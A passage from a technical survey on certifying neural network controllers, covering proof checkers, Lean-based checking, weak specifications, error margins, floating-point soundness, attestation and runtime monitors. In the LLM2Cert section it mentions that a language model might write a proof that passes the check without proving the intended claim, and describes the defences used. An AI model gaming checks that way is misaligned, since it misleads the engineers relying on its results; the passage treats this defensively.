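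Isac and colleagues tested the method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where Marabou reported no violation in 113 cases. The proofs for 97 of these passed completely. Across all the proofs, 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves failed, probably because of rounding errors. A slower and more exact solver, cvc5, then confirmed each failed leaf in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right in those cases too. Producing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average.

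Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts producing a proof, so checking the proof would not catch an error in the simplification. The proofs can also be enormous. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, some networks have no short proof of this kind.

The proof checker must now be trusted in place of the larger program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the checker should therefore meet a higher standard, ideally a proof of its own soundness. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) proved parts of the checker's soundness. They rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that calculates with exact numbers instead of rounded ones. They proved that a contradiction at a leaf rules out a violation there, and that the two cases of every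 ReLU split cover all possibilities. They left the task of proving the whole program correct to future work.

On 90 problems from robot navigation, the original proof checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof, while the new, exact one took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the new checker easy to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

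### What Lean checks in TorchLean

Lean is another language for writing both programs and proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every proof. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, use Lean to define neural networks so that execution and proofs refer to the same mathematical object. They worry that errors in the steps between a trained network and the file a verifier reads could result in a certificate for a different computation from the one intended.

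External solvers may supply bounds, and how much Lean checks depends on the file format. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* describes a deliberately small format for results from α,β-CROWN, which divides the states into boxes and computes a lower bound for each. Lean confirms that every box lies inside the declared region, that each box marked as verified has a lower bound above the required threshold, and that the file is consistent. It does not recompute the lower bounds, which is the hardest part of the work, so α,β-CROWN must be trusted to compute them correctly.

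The listed checks also don't test whether the boxes together cover the whole region, so by that description, a file could pass even if it left out the one box containing a violation. Isac and colleagues' proof checker does require each split to cover both cases. George and colleagues describe a richer format in which Lean repeats the calculation for each part of the network, which would remove the need to trust the lower bounds.

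More checking currently yields fewer results and takes longer. Of 30 properties of an image classifier, Lean confirmed 6, while an external program reported 13 as verified. Even those 6 results rely on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about. In an experiment with a neural policy and its Lyapunov function, one stage of training took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic.

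### A language model as the learner

A learner that doesn't have to be trusted can be a language model. In *LLM2Cert*, by Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes a certificate and, if the system has inputs, a policy. Both are formulas rather than neural networks. The program first tests them on sampled states, which in the paper's words "provides no guarantee", and then sends each required inequality to an SMT solver or to Lean. If a proof fails, the language model receives the counterexample or the error message and tries again.

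In one example with two state variables, the language model proposed a circular safe region and a policy that pushes towards its centre. SMT solvers confirmed that the policy respects the actuator limits and that the region contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. The inequality for the motion contained a cosine, which only one of the solvers could handle on an unbounded region, and that solver ran out of time. A language model then wrote a Lean proof, which passed on the third attempt.

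A language model might write a proof that passes the check without proving the intended claim, so the design lets it write only the body of a proof, not the statement. An audit rejects proofs that contain placeholders or assume anything beyond Lean's standard axioms. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that their inequalities imply safety or stability, so Lean checks the proof rule too.

The system verified 81 of 105 test problems, compared with 63 for a single proposal without feedback. It verified 57 when restricted to SMT solvers and 60 when restricted to Lean. The 81 successes required 296 separate inequalities. Lean proved 43 of them, and the system accepted the other 253 based on an SMT solver's result, so the solvers must still be trusted.

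Cao and colleagues also re-examined certificates from five earlier methods, which had verified 19 systems under their own conditions. Some of those conditions leave out a small area around the resting point or tolerate small numerical errors. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed under the exact conditions. The other eight aren't necessarily wrong, but the relaxed conditions had not proved the full claim.

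### Valid certificates that prove very little

Even a correct check can give a useless guarantee if the specification is weak. In an extreme case, a typo could leave the set of starting states empty. The constant function B(x) = 1 would then be a valid barrier certificate for every policy, with λ = 1, because there would be no starting state where B must be zero or less. If the unsafe set were empty instead, B(x) = −1 would work for every policy.

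Less obvious cases are more likely to go unnoticed. For example, a policy might steer by −0.7x within 10 centimetres of the centre and not at all elsewhere. It is provably safe if the vehicle starts within that range, but the vehicle leaves the lane if it starts 20 centimetres out. The claim that the policy "has a safety certificate" is consistent with both facts.

An unsafe set can leave out a real danger. If the unsafe set covers only the right edge of the lane, a policy that always steers 0.2 to the left is provably safe, even though it takes a vehicle starting at 0.5 over the left edge in eight steps.

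A disturbance bound can be set too low. The function |x| − 0.8 proves that the policy u = −0.7x keeps the vehicle in its lane as long as no gust moves it by more than 0.4 metres in one step. If gusts of 0.6 metres occur, two in a row can push the vehicle out of its lane from a permitted starting state. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes weaker gusts.

No proof checker can catch these faults, but people who know nothing about neural networks can spot many of them. A driver or a pilot can say whether the list of dangers is complete, and an operator can compare the starting set with records of where the machine really starts. Engineers with access to the machine and its surroundings can test the dynamics model and measure the wind. Specialists in formal verification are needed to examine the proof rule and the checker, and they can do most of this work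 without access to the machine. The contest organisers have published their evaluation platform, so outsiders can test checkers on their own computers.

The manufacturer or someone with similar access has to confirm which policy is running. An outside auditor can still test the specification by trying to certify policies known to be dangerous, such as one that never steers and one that always steers left. If the checker accepts a certificate for any of these policies, either the specification is too weak or the checker is unsound.

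## From the verified policy to the running controller

A proof about a policy covers a real machine if, at every step, the machine's behaviour stays within what the checker allowed for. The checker examined a mathematical function in a model, but the machine runs a deployed controller made up of stored numbers, code that prepares the inputs and limits the outputs, a particular chip, sensors and motors. Each of these can shift the next state slightly. The proof still applies to the machine as long as the margin in the one-step condition can absorb the total shift.

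### How much error a margin absorbs

Suppose the checker has proved the one-step condition with a margin m at every safe state:

B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) − m.

The machine applies an action that differs from π(x) by at most δ. Let L_u bound how far the next state moves per unit change in the action, and let L_B be the certificate's Lipschitz constant. The next state then moves by at most L_u·δ, so the certificate's value there changes by at most L_B·L_u·δ. The original condition, without the margin, still holds if

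L_B·L_u·δ ≤ m.

The starting and separation conditions don't involve the action, so the safety proof still holds. The error can differ at every step, and an adversary could even choose it, as long as it never exceeds δ.

For the vehicle in its lane, with u = −0.7x, B(x) = |x| − 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the margin is 0.4 and both constants are 1. The steering can therefore be wrong by up to 0.4 at every step. A larger error could take the vehicle out of the certified set. From the edge of the set at 0.8, the vehicle should move to 0.4, and an error of 0.4 can put it back at 0.8.

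An error in the measured position matters less, because the policy multiplies it by 0.7. The action is wrong by at most 0.4 if the position is wrong by at most 0.571 metres. The drift can also be stronger than the engineer thought. If the true model is 1.6x + u instead of 1.2x + u, the closed loop is 0.9x instead of 0.5x, and the difference is less than 0.4 everywhere inside the lane. (With λ = 1 the certificate would remain valid up to 1.7, where the vehicle stops returning to the centre and merely holds its offset.)

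The policy u = −1.7x has the same certificate and the same margin, but it copes with different faults.

| Change, with everything else as verified | Limit for u = −0.7x | Limit for u = −1.7x |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the steering action | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error in the measured position | 0.571 m | 0.235 m |
| Drift coefficient, verified at 1.2 | −0.2 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.6 |

The steeper policy can handle more drift, but it reacts more strongly to a faulty sensor. The policy u = −2.2x sends x to −x, so it has no margin. If its sensor overstates every offset by one centimetre, a vehicle that starts at 0.5 swings 2.2 centimetres wider at each step and leaves the lane after 23 steps.

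### One margin for all the errors

Simultaneous errors draw on the same margin. If the drift coefficient is a, the position error e and the steering error d, the certificate for u = −0.7x remains valid when

|a − 1.2| + 0.7|e| + |d| ≤ 0.4.

A coefficient of 1.4 takes up 0.2 and a position error of 0.2 takes up 0.14, which leaves 0.06 for the steering. If all three errors reached the limits in the table at once, the vehicle could go from 0.5 to 1.25 in one step. A gust of wind also counts towards the total.

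The checker's own approximation also uses up margin. When this policy was checked at seven grid points, most of the margin went to covering the gaps between them, leaving a guaranteed margin of only about 0.037 in those gaps. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.2 for deployment requires 13 points. Lv and colleagues reserve margins of this kind for all three inequalities.

Certificates for random systems may have much smaller margins. For the vehicle in gusty wind, the certificate 4x² falls by only about 0.004 per step on average just outside the target, so the proof fails once the steering error can reach 0.01. A target twice as wide would raise this limit to about 0.083, so the tolerance depends on the target the engineer has promised as well as on the policy.

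An error beyond the limit doesn't always lead to an accident. If the steering can be wrong by 0.45, the vehicle can leave the certified set of |x| ≤ 0.8, but it stays within |x| ≤ 0.9, which is still inside its lane. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves a similar general result for control barrier functions. The machine stays inside the original safe set when errors in the action are small, and inside an inflated set when they are larger. Whether that is good enough depends on the distance between the inflated set and the danger. Like the lane calculation, the paper treats an error in the state estimate as an error in the action.

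Proofs of settling are more fragile than proofs of safety. The Lyapunov function |x| falls by 0.5|x| per step, so its margin shrinks to zero at the centre. With steering errors of up to δ, the vehicle is guaranteed to settle only within about 2δ of the centre.

### Designing the tolerance in advance

Engineers can also choose the tolerance first and then train a network to stay within it. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) start from a controller that, at each step, solves an optimisation problem to plan several steps ahead and applies only the first action. This controller is reliable but slow, so they train a network to imitate it. They treat the network's error as a disturbance of at most ε to the action, which moves the next state by at most L_u·ε. They design the original controller to withstand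 disturbances of that size.

They then have to guarantee that the network's error is at most ε, including between the training examples. Their bound depends on how densely the examples cover the states and how fast the outputs of the planner and the network can change from one state to the next. A network that meets the bound inherits the planner's guarantees of safety and stability, with no separate check after training. They demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

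The planner must allow for errors that accumulate over its whole horizon. With a drift factor of 1.2 per step, the formula in the planning paper multiplies a one-step error by about 26 over ten steps, and the paper acknowledges that such allowances can in extreme cases leave no feasible plan. A certificate must allow for only one step of error, because the one-step condition applies again from whatever state the machine reaches.

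### When a different function is running

An engineer might retrain a policy after the check, or load an old file by mistake. Repeating the one-step check on the file that will run would address this, but comparing the two policies directly may take less work. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes equivalence verification, which checks whether two fixed networks agree exactly or within a tolerance. If a new steering policy provably stays within 0.4 of the old one throughout the lane, the old certificate covers it without a new analysis of the vehicle.

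For example, u = −0.9x differs from u = −0.7x by at most 0.2 and passes the comparison. The policy u = −1.7x differs by up to 1 and fails, although the same certificate is valid for it. A failed comparison therefore means only that the engineer has to run the full check.

The code around the network can change the policy while the network's weights stay the same. If the verified policy expects metres and the vehicle's software supplies centimetres, an offset of 0.5 metres produces a steering correction of −35 instead of −0.35. Most networks also expect normalised inputs, scaled to a standard range. A subtler fault is software that keeps updating its normalisation constants from recent data, so that the policy gradually diverges from the verified one. George and colleagues list mismatched preprocessing, wrong number types and networks left in training mode among the ordinary bugs of this kind.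 Such bugs are hard to notice because the program often runs without an error message.

Limits on the output matter too. Suppose the motor cannot steer by more than 0.3. At the edge of the lane the policy outputs 0.7, so the applied action is off by 0.4, which is just within the margin. With a tighter limit, the one-step condition fails near the edge. Engineers can avoid both problems by including the scaling and the limits in the function being verified. Clipping an action u to the range [−c, c] needs only two ReLU units, since it equals −c + ReLU(u + c) − ReLU(u − c).

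Reinforcement learning often trains a policy that outputs an average action and a spread, and draws each action at random to explore. Engineers usually switch the randomness off in deployment and apply the average. A proof for the average action doesn't cover a machine that still acts randomly. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, it exceeds the lane's tolerance of 0.4 about once every 16,000 steps, or every 26 minutes at ten steps per second. Verifying the version that will run avoids this problem. If that version has to act randomly, engineers can cut the noise off at a fixed limit or use a certificate for random systems that includes the noise.

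### Fewer bits per number

Small onboard computers often require quantisation, which means storing a network's weights and intermediate values with fewer bits. For a simple policy, the effect is easy to calculate. If the computer can store only multiples of one eighth, the steering weight −0.7 becomes −0.75, and the action changes by at most 0.05 inside the lane.

In a deep network, each layer's rounding errors pass through all the later layers. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) reports that there are analyses of particular architectures but no generally applicable bound on the resulting error. It studies networks defined by an equation, like those of Calafiore and El Ghaoui, where the margin that guarantees a unique solution is also a natural measure of how much rounding the network can tolerate. *Quantized Online LQR* (2026) proves a stronger result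 for linear controllers. Under its conditions, the original controller's Lyapunov function still decreases when the quantised controller is used, so the original stability certificate remains valid.

That result concerns rounding the controller's coefficients, and rounding the action has a different effect. If the vehicle can only steer in multiples of 0.1, it gets no correction within about 7 centimetres of the centre, because the policy's steering command there is smaller than 0.05 and rounds to zero. The vehicle stays safe, but it wanders within 10 centimetres of the centre instead of settling there.

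Without a general bound, the practical remedy is to check the quantised network itself, or to compare it with the original and confirm that the difference is within the tolerance.

### When the timing differs

Some proofs assume that the controller reacts continuously, but a computer measures the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement. For example, a controller might set a vehicle's sideways speed to −5x metres per second, where x is its offset in metres from the lane centre. In continuous time, the vehicle returns smoothly to the centre from any offset. If the computer updates the speed only every half second, each interval takes the vehicle from x to x − 2.5x, or −1.5x. Starting at 0.5, it moves to −0.75 and then towards 1.125, so it leaves the lane within a second. If the computer updates the speed every tenth of a second, the offset halves over each interval.

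Engineers can avoid the mismatch by putting the holding period into the dynamics model and proving the condition for whole intervals. They must also bound the motion within each interval, because a proof that covers only the measurement times would allow the vehicle to leave its lane and return between measurements. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) bounds a related gap for certificates learned from recorded trajectories. It compares the certificate's fastest rise at any moment with its fastest average rise between two recorded moments. The difference determines how much stricter the condition on the recorded data has to be.

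Delay can make a safe policy unsafe, and this can't be detected from the certificate. Without delay, the same certificate covers the policies u = −0.7x and u = −1.7x with the same margin. Now suppose each correction depends on the position one step earlier. From 0.5, with an earlier reading of 0.5 too, the first policy moves the vehicle to 0.25, −0.05, −0.235 and −0.247, and then back towards the centre. The second moves it to −0.25 and then to −1.15, outside the lane.

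The remedy is to add the earlier position to the vehicle's state. The state then has two numbers, so the engineer needs a new certificate that depends on both. If the delay varies, the check has to cover every delay that can occur.

### Cameras, models and the edge of the proof

A policy rarely receives the true state. It may get an estimate from several sensors, or a camera image from which it must infer the position. A checker can include a filter that combines sensor readings, because engineers know its equations, but they have no comparable equation for how a road will look to a camera in every kind of light.

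They can instead divide the work. The certificate requires the measured position to be within 0.571 metres of the true position, or less if other errors use part of the margin, and a separate team tests whether the camera software achieves this. The proof then depends on the test results, which usually establish a probability rather than a certainty, and on the test conditions resembling those on the roads where the vehicle will drive.

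*Neural Barriers* (2026) shows how such probabilities carry over to the dynamics. It uses a network to estimate the forces that the model leaves out, based on imperfect estimates of the state. If two successive state estimates are both within a distance q of the truth with probability at least 1 − α, the network's error is at most

L/2 + (L_h + 2)q

with the same probability. The term 2q arises because both estimates can be wrong, and L_h·q because the network evaluates its answer at a slightly wrong state. The constant L bounds how quickly the error can change between measurements. Engineers can charge this error to the margin like any other model error. But the probability applies to one moment. With α = 0.01, the bound could fail about ten times in 1,000 steps, so a proof about a long drive needs a much smaller α or further reasoning about how the failures are related.

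When no formula bounds the model error, engineers have to measure it, as Albool and Shoukry did for their simulated running robot. Measurements can show that the error exceeds the tolerance, but they can't rule out a larger error in an untested state. The surroundings may also change later, for example when a new obstacle appears, and the certificate may then need repair.

Even with an exact model, the proof holds only in the region that the checker covered. If a collision pushes the vehicle to an offset of 1.1 metres, the proof no longer applies, although this policy would bring it back to 0.55. The proof also doesn't apply if the operator switches the controller on at an offset of 0.9 metres, which is outside the set of starting states. An interlock that blocks startup unless the vehicle is within 0.5 metres of the centre can prevent this. To handle collisions, the machine needs a way to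 detect that it has left the region, and a backup that works outside it.

### Arithmetic on a real chip

Most computers store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x/(|x| + 1), an activation function in some networks. In exact arithmetic, its value never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less when x is about three millionths higher.

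The order of operations also affects the result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many units working in parallel, so the order can vary between devices, software libraries and even runs.

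Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating point error can make a proof false. They took image classifiers for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that no small change to certain images would alter the answer. For several standard implementations of the networks, they found small changes that did. They proposed either modelling the arithmetic accurately or conservatively, or using quantised networks that avoid floating point.

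In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A checker is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can produce in the environment where it runs. A checker that calculates without rounding achieves only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network also runs without rounding.

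The test networks behaved differently in different computing environments. All eight verifiers tested (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) missed some of the bad behaviour, so none was practically sound.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order of operations is too hard in general. But they prove that a standard method of bounding outputs is practically sound if the deployed network always uses the same order of operations and the checker matches its order, precision and rounding rules. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error.

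### How much rounding matters for control

Rounding errors are unlikely to matter for a policy that has a comfortable margin and wasn't designed to exploit them. A single 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while the lane example tolerates a steering error of 0.4. Rounding could matter when the margin is as thin as the 10⁻⁷ in Mandal and colleagues' docking certificate.

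*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) supports this distinction. It examines a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers in exact arithmetic. Murray searched for false certificates on normally trained networks and found none among the test images at the usual tolerances. But someone who controls the weights can increase the rounding errors about a million-fold while barely affecting accuracy. One such network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent for the original, but at least 24 of its certificates were false.

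Engineers need not trust whoever supplies a policy, provided the checker accounts for the arithmetic of the deployed controller. But according to Murray, many leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume exact arithmetic.

He also shows how to calculate a bound on the rounding error. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by up to a known factor, and it adds a limited error of its own. For example, if each of three layers can double the incoming error and adds at most one millionth, the errors after the layers are at most one, three and seven millionths. The bound holds for any order of summation, provided that no number overflows, which the method checks separately. For a policy, such a bound over the whole certified region would give a value for δ, which engineers could compare with the margin.

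For the classifiers, accounting for rounding didn't reduce the number of inputs certified in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the program certified slightly fewer inputs on five of six networks, and the share it certified on the sixth fell by 27 percentage points. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certified none. The theory doesn't yet cover smooth activation functions such as tanh, which are common in control policies, or the merged operations and special hardware that speed up many deployed networks.

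A more direct approach is to verify the program code that will run. Manino and colleagues argue that this is necessary for safety-critical machines, and note that errors in converting between number types have destroyed a rocket worth $370 million. ONNX, the common exchange format for neural networks, omits implementation details that such a check would need. They therefore wrote 912 test cases in C with known correct answers, using networks of up to 170,000 weights, and ran eight general software verifiers on them. On average the tools gave the correct answer in 11 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools have improved over the years, but they can't yet replace specialised neural network checkers.

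### Showing which controller is on the machine

Even a perfect check of a policy gives no assurance if a different controller is running. This matters most to outsiders, such as regulators and customers, who may see only the proof and the finished machine. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to trust that the proof "actually pertains to the system in question". She names cryptographic proofs, protected computing hardware and supply-chain security as relevant fields, and says that adapting them requires further work.

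The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of a file. The checker's report can list the hashes of the policy, the certificate, the dynamics model, the specification, the normalisation constants and the output limits. Anyone with the files can confirm that they match the report. However, a matching hash doesn't show that the machine has loaded that file, or that its chip and software library will compute the outputs assumed in the verification.

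A deployed controller is usually a compiled program, and an outsider can learn little about its source code from its hash. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. An auditor can therefore rebuild the controller and compare hashes to detect whether the manufacturer secretly changed the program after compiling it. This comparison cannot reveal a fault in the compiler that everyone used, or establish that the source code computes the function that the checker examined.

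An auditor can use remote attestation to find out what software a particular machine has loaded. A protected chip records the hashes of the software as it loads and signs the list with a secret key. The auditor must trust the chip's maker and the secrecy of the key. The record usually describes the software at start-up, so it may not reveal an attack that later changes the weights in memory. Attestation also doesn't cover the computer's connections, so the right policy could be running while a second program sends commands to the motors or a miscalibrated sensor supplies the wrong position.

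A cryptographic proof of inference applies to a single output. The machine's operator commits to a network in advance, for example by publishing a hash of its weights, and later proves that this network produces a given action from a given input. A zero-knowledge version does this without revealing the weights, so a manufacturer could keep its policy secret. These proofs take far more computation than running the network, so they are better suited to investigating an incident than to approving ten actions per second. They usually use whole-number arithmetic, so the engineer has to verify the version of the policy that uses the same arithmetic. They also don't show that the input accurately described the world.

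Two computers can run the same network correctly and still get slightly different outputs because of floating-point arithmetic. *TAO* (2025) therefore accepts a result if each operation is within a set tolerance. Its protocol doesn't need trusted hardware. It accepts a result unless someone disputes it, in which case it narrows the dispute to a single operation that takes little computation to recheck. For a controller, the combined tolerance would have to be smaller than the δ that the certificate allows. *TAO* sets its tolerances partly from proven bounds on rounding and partly from errors observed in practice, and only the proven bounds could support a safety proof.

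### Compiling the function that was checked

These tools establish the identity of a file or a result, but none shows that the program computes the verified function. Conversion between file formats is one weak point. George and colleagues point out that some export tools record only the operations from one sample run, so they miss any branch that run did not take. TorchLean's shared definition of the network reduces the problem, but its proofs do not cover the fast GPU routines, which users have to trust.

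*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an earlier version of ARIA's programme plan, describes software that would store models, specifications and networks and check proofs about them. As a "stretch goal", the software could also compile a network into an executable package, with high assurance that the package implements exactly the function that was verified. CompCert, a C compiler, is a precedent for ordinary programs. Its developers gave a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves as the source code prescribes.

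For a neural policy, "exactly" would need a careful definition, because no floating-point program exactly reproduces a function of real numbers. Either the checker has to verify the function as the chip rounds it, or the compiler has to supply a proven bound on the difference between the function and the compiled program. With such a bound, the engineer could use the inequality L_B·L_u·δ ≤ m to check that the certificate covers the compiled program. The machine would still need attestation to show that it had loaded that program, and its sensors, motors and timing would need separate tests.

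## Monitoring and repairing the certificate after deployment

Attestation can show that the verified policy is running, but the floor may get wet, an obstacle may appear, or engineers may retrain the policy. A certificate network may also be too large for any checker to finish verifying before deployment. In such cases engineers can check the certificate while the machine runs, or repair it after a change without starting again.

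### Checking only the states just ahead

A full check covers every state the machine could be in, although a single run visits very few of them. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu describe a monitor that checks the certificate only in states the machine could soon reach. At regular intervals, the monitor reads the current state and computes a region that is certain to contain every state the machine can reach within a set time. A local checker tests the certificate's conditions throughout that region, and the monitor issues a warning if they fail anywhere in it.

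Checking only the region ahead can save more computation as the number of dimensions grows. If a grid needs 100 points along each direction, covering a six-dimensional space takes a trillion points, while covering one trajectory takes about 100. The region ahead is wider than a single trajectory, so the real saving is smaller.

Because checking takes time, the monitor has to look further ahead than the warning time the machine needs. Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time, such as the time a vehicle takes to stop. Each check must cover the next 2ε + h and finish in less than ε. The result of a check that starts at time t may not arrive until almost t + ε, and the monitor then relies on it until the next result, which may not arrive until almost t + 2ε. The first result must still cover a further h at that point. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and a stopping time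 of 2 seconds, each check has to look 2.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds.

If the monitor meets this deadline and has issued no warning by time t, the soundness theorem guarantees that the certificate's condition holds along the machine's actual trajectory until at least t + h. The proof is by induction, since each check covers the period in which the next one is running. The first stretch of length ε + h has to pass before the machine sets off, because the monitor needs a head start. If checks take longer than ε, several can run in parallel, each covering a period further ahead to make up for its delay.

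### What the monitor must know about the controller

Henzinger and colleagues treat the policy as a black box, but their monitor needs the dynamics model and limits on the actions to compute the region the system could reach. Suppose the vehicle's motor cannot steer by more than 0.3. A vehicle at the centre of the lane must be within 0.3 metres of the centre after one step, 0.66 after two and 1.09 after three. The monitor can therefore rule out an accident in the next two steps whatever the policy does, without using the certificate. It can't rule out an accident over three steps, even though the policy u = −0.7x would keep the vehicle at the centre.

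The monitor checks the certificate only when the region ahead contains an unsafe state. For a ReLU certificate, it then follows the zero level set one linear region at a time, as the boundary-following method for full checks does, but only through states that the machine can reach soon.

The policy matters again at this stage because its action affects which way the machine is moving at the zero level, and therefore whether the machine crosses it. The soundness theorem assumes a local checker that is correct for the closed loop, which includes the policy.

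A checker that can't see the policy could require every action within the limits to satisfy the condition. That would be sound but far too strict for the lane. At 0.8, a correction of 0.3 in the wrong direction breaks the condition, so the monitor would warn about every policy. If the checker required only that some allowed action satisfy the condition, as with a control barrier function, it would pass even the policy that never steers. A sound and useful check needs either the policy itself or limits on its actions that are tight in each part of the state space.

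### The satellite study

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on the chaser satellite, which receives a new thrust command every 0.1 seconds. They compared it with a full check of four certificate networks, using 323 runs from random starting states.

| Certificate network | Full check | Runs with a warning, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 s | 0 | 0 |
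| 4 layers of 8 | Valid, after 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | Invalid, after 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found faults in a certificate whose validity the full check could not decide in two hours, and it averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step. But the theorem requires every check to meet the deadline. Checks take longest near the edge of the certified set, where the region ahead crosses more pieces of the zero level set and a late answer does the most harm.

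The number of warnings rises with the lookahead because a longer lookahead covers more states, including many that the satellite would never visit. A warning therefore means that the certificate may fail at some state within the lookahead, not that the satellite is about to hit its target. The low counts at 4 seconds also show that an invalid certificate can hold over a large part of the state space.

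### A fallback that can still act

A warning can prevent an accident only if it comes while the accident is still avoidable. The vehicle that can steer by only 0.1, for instance, can no longer stay in the lane at an offset of 0.51, which is 22 steps before it reaches the edge. A warning 20 steps before the edge would therefore come too late. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to any monitor.

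The usual remedy is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from an unverified advanced controller to a baseline controller with a safety proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the decision module must do more than check whether the next state is safe, because a system in a safe state may already be unable to avoid a crash. For example, a car one metre from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but at high speed it can't brake in time.

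In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) call a state recoverable if the baseline controller can take over there and keep the machine safe forever. The decision module must switch to the baseline if the advanced controller's proposed action could make the machine unsafe during the next control period or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period. Under this rule, a machine that starts in a recoverable state stays safe, because at every step either the proposed action safely leads to another recoverable state or the baseline takes over from the current one.

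A barrier certificate for the baseline controller identifies recoverable states. Because the certificate is for the baseline, engineers can retrain the advanced policy as often as they like without rechecking anything.

Damare and colleagues' module decides quickly by predicting the certificate's value one control period ahead from its present value and rates of change, allowing for the largest possible error in that prediction. They used it with a neural network that controls voltage in a small power grid, and a conventional controller as the baseline. The design kept the grid safe in a detailed simulator, even when they attacked the neural network.

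Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. Their version retrains the neural controller while the baseline is in control, then hands control back. Damare and colleagues return control when the machine seems likely to stay within bounds for several steps. They can judge this with a rule of thumb because the decision module will switch again if the rule is wrong. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a design with several backup controllers that run at different sampling rates, so the machine can choose one that suits its limited computing resources.

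A verified baseline can be hard to build when the dynamics are nonlinear. Mehmood and colleagues avoid the need for one by storing a checked plan. At each step the advanced controller proposes a command, and a second controller, also unverified, proposes a plan that begins with it. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the machine safe forever, for example by stopping a car at the roadside, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the stored plan. A machine that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one.

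In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but with this architecture the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The method relies on an accurate model at run time and on plans that stay safe indefinitely. In this version, a plan ends by repeating its last command. This keeps a parked car safe but not the vehicle in its lane, because any gust would push it off centre and it would then drift out of the lane.

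### Betting against a certificate

These monitors and decision modules all use a dynamics model, so they can give wrong results if the model is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs neither the model nor the policy. It applies to random systems, where a certificate B is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state and must not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor tests the last condition statistically, using the states it observes as the machine runs.

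It does so by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. The monitor starts with £1. Before each step it chooses a stake s, using only what it has seen so far, and after the step it multiplies its money by

1 + s × (change in B).

The stake must be small enough that the money can never become negative. If the certificate's condition holds, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so by the maximal inequality for gamblers, the probability of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. A monitor that raises the alarm at £20 therefore gives a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of runs, however long they last.

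Suppose the dynamics have changed and B now rises by 0.05 at every step. With a stake of 4, the monitor's money grows by a fifth each step and reaches £20 after 17 steps. If B started at 0.1, it has reached 0.95 by then, almost the level that the certificate requires at unsafe states. The method limits false alarms but does not guarantee that an alarm will come in time, or at all. Designers can make the monitor react faster early in a run if they accept a higher bound on false alarms.

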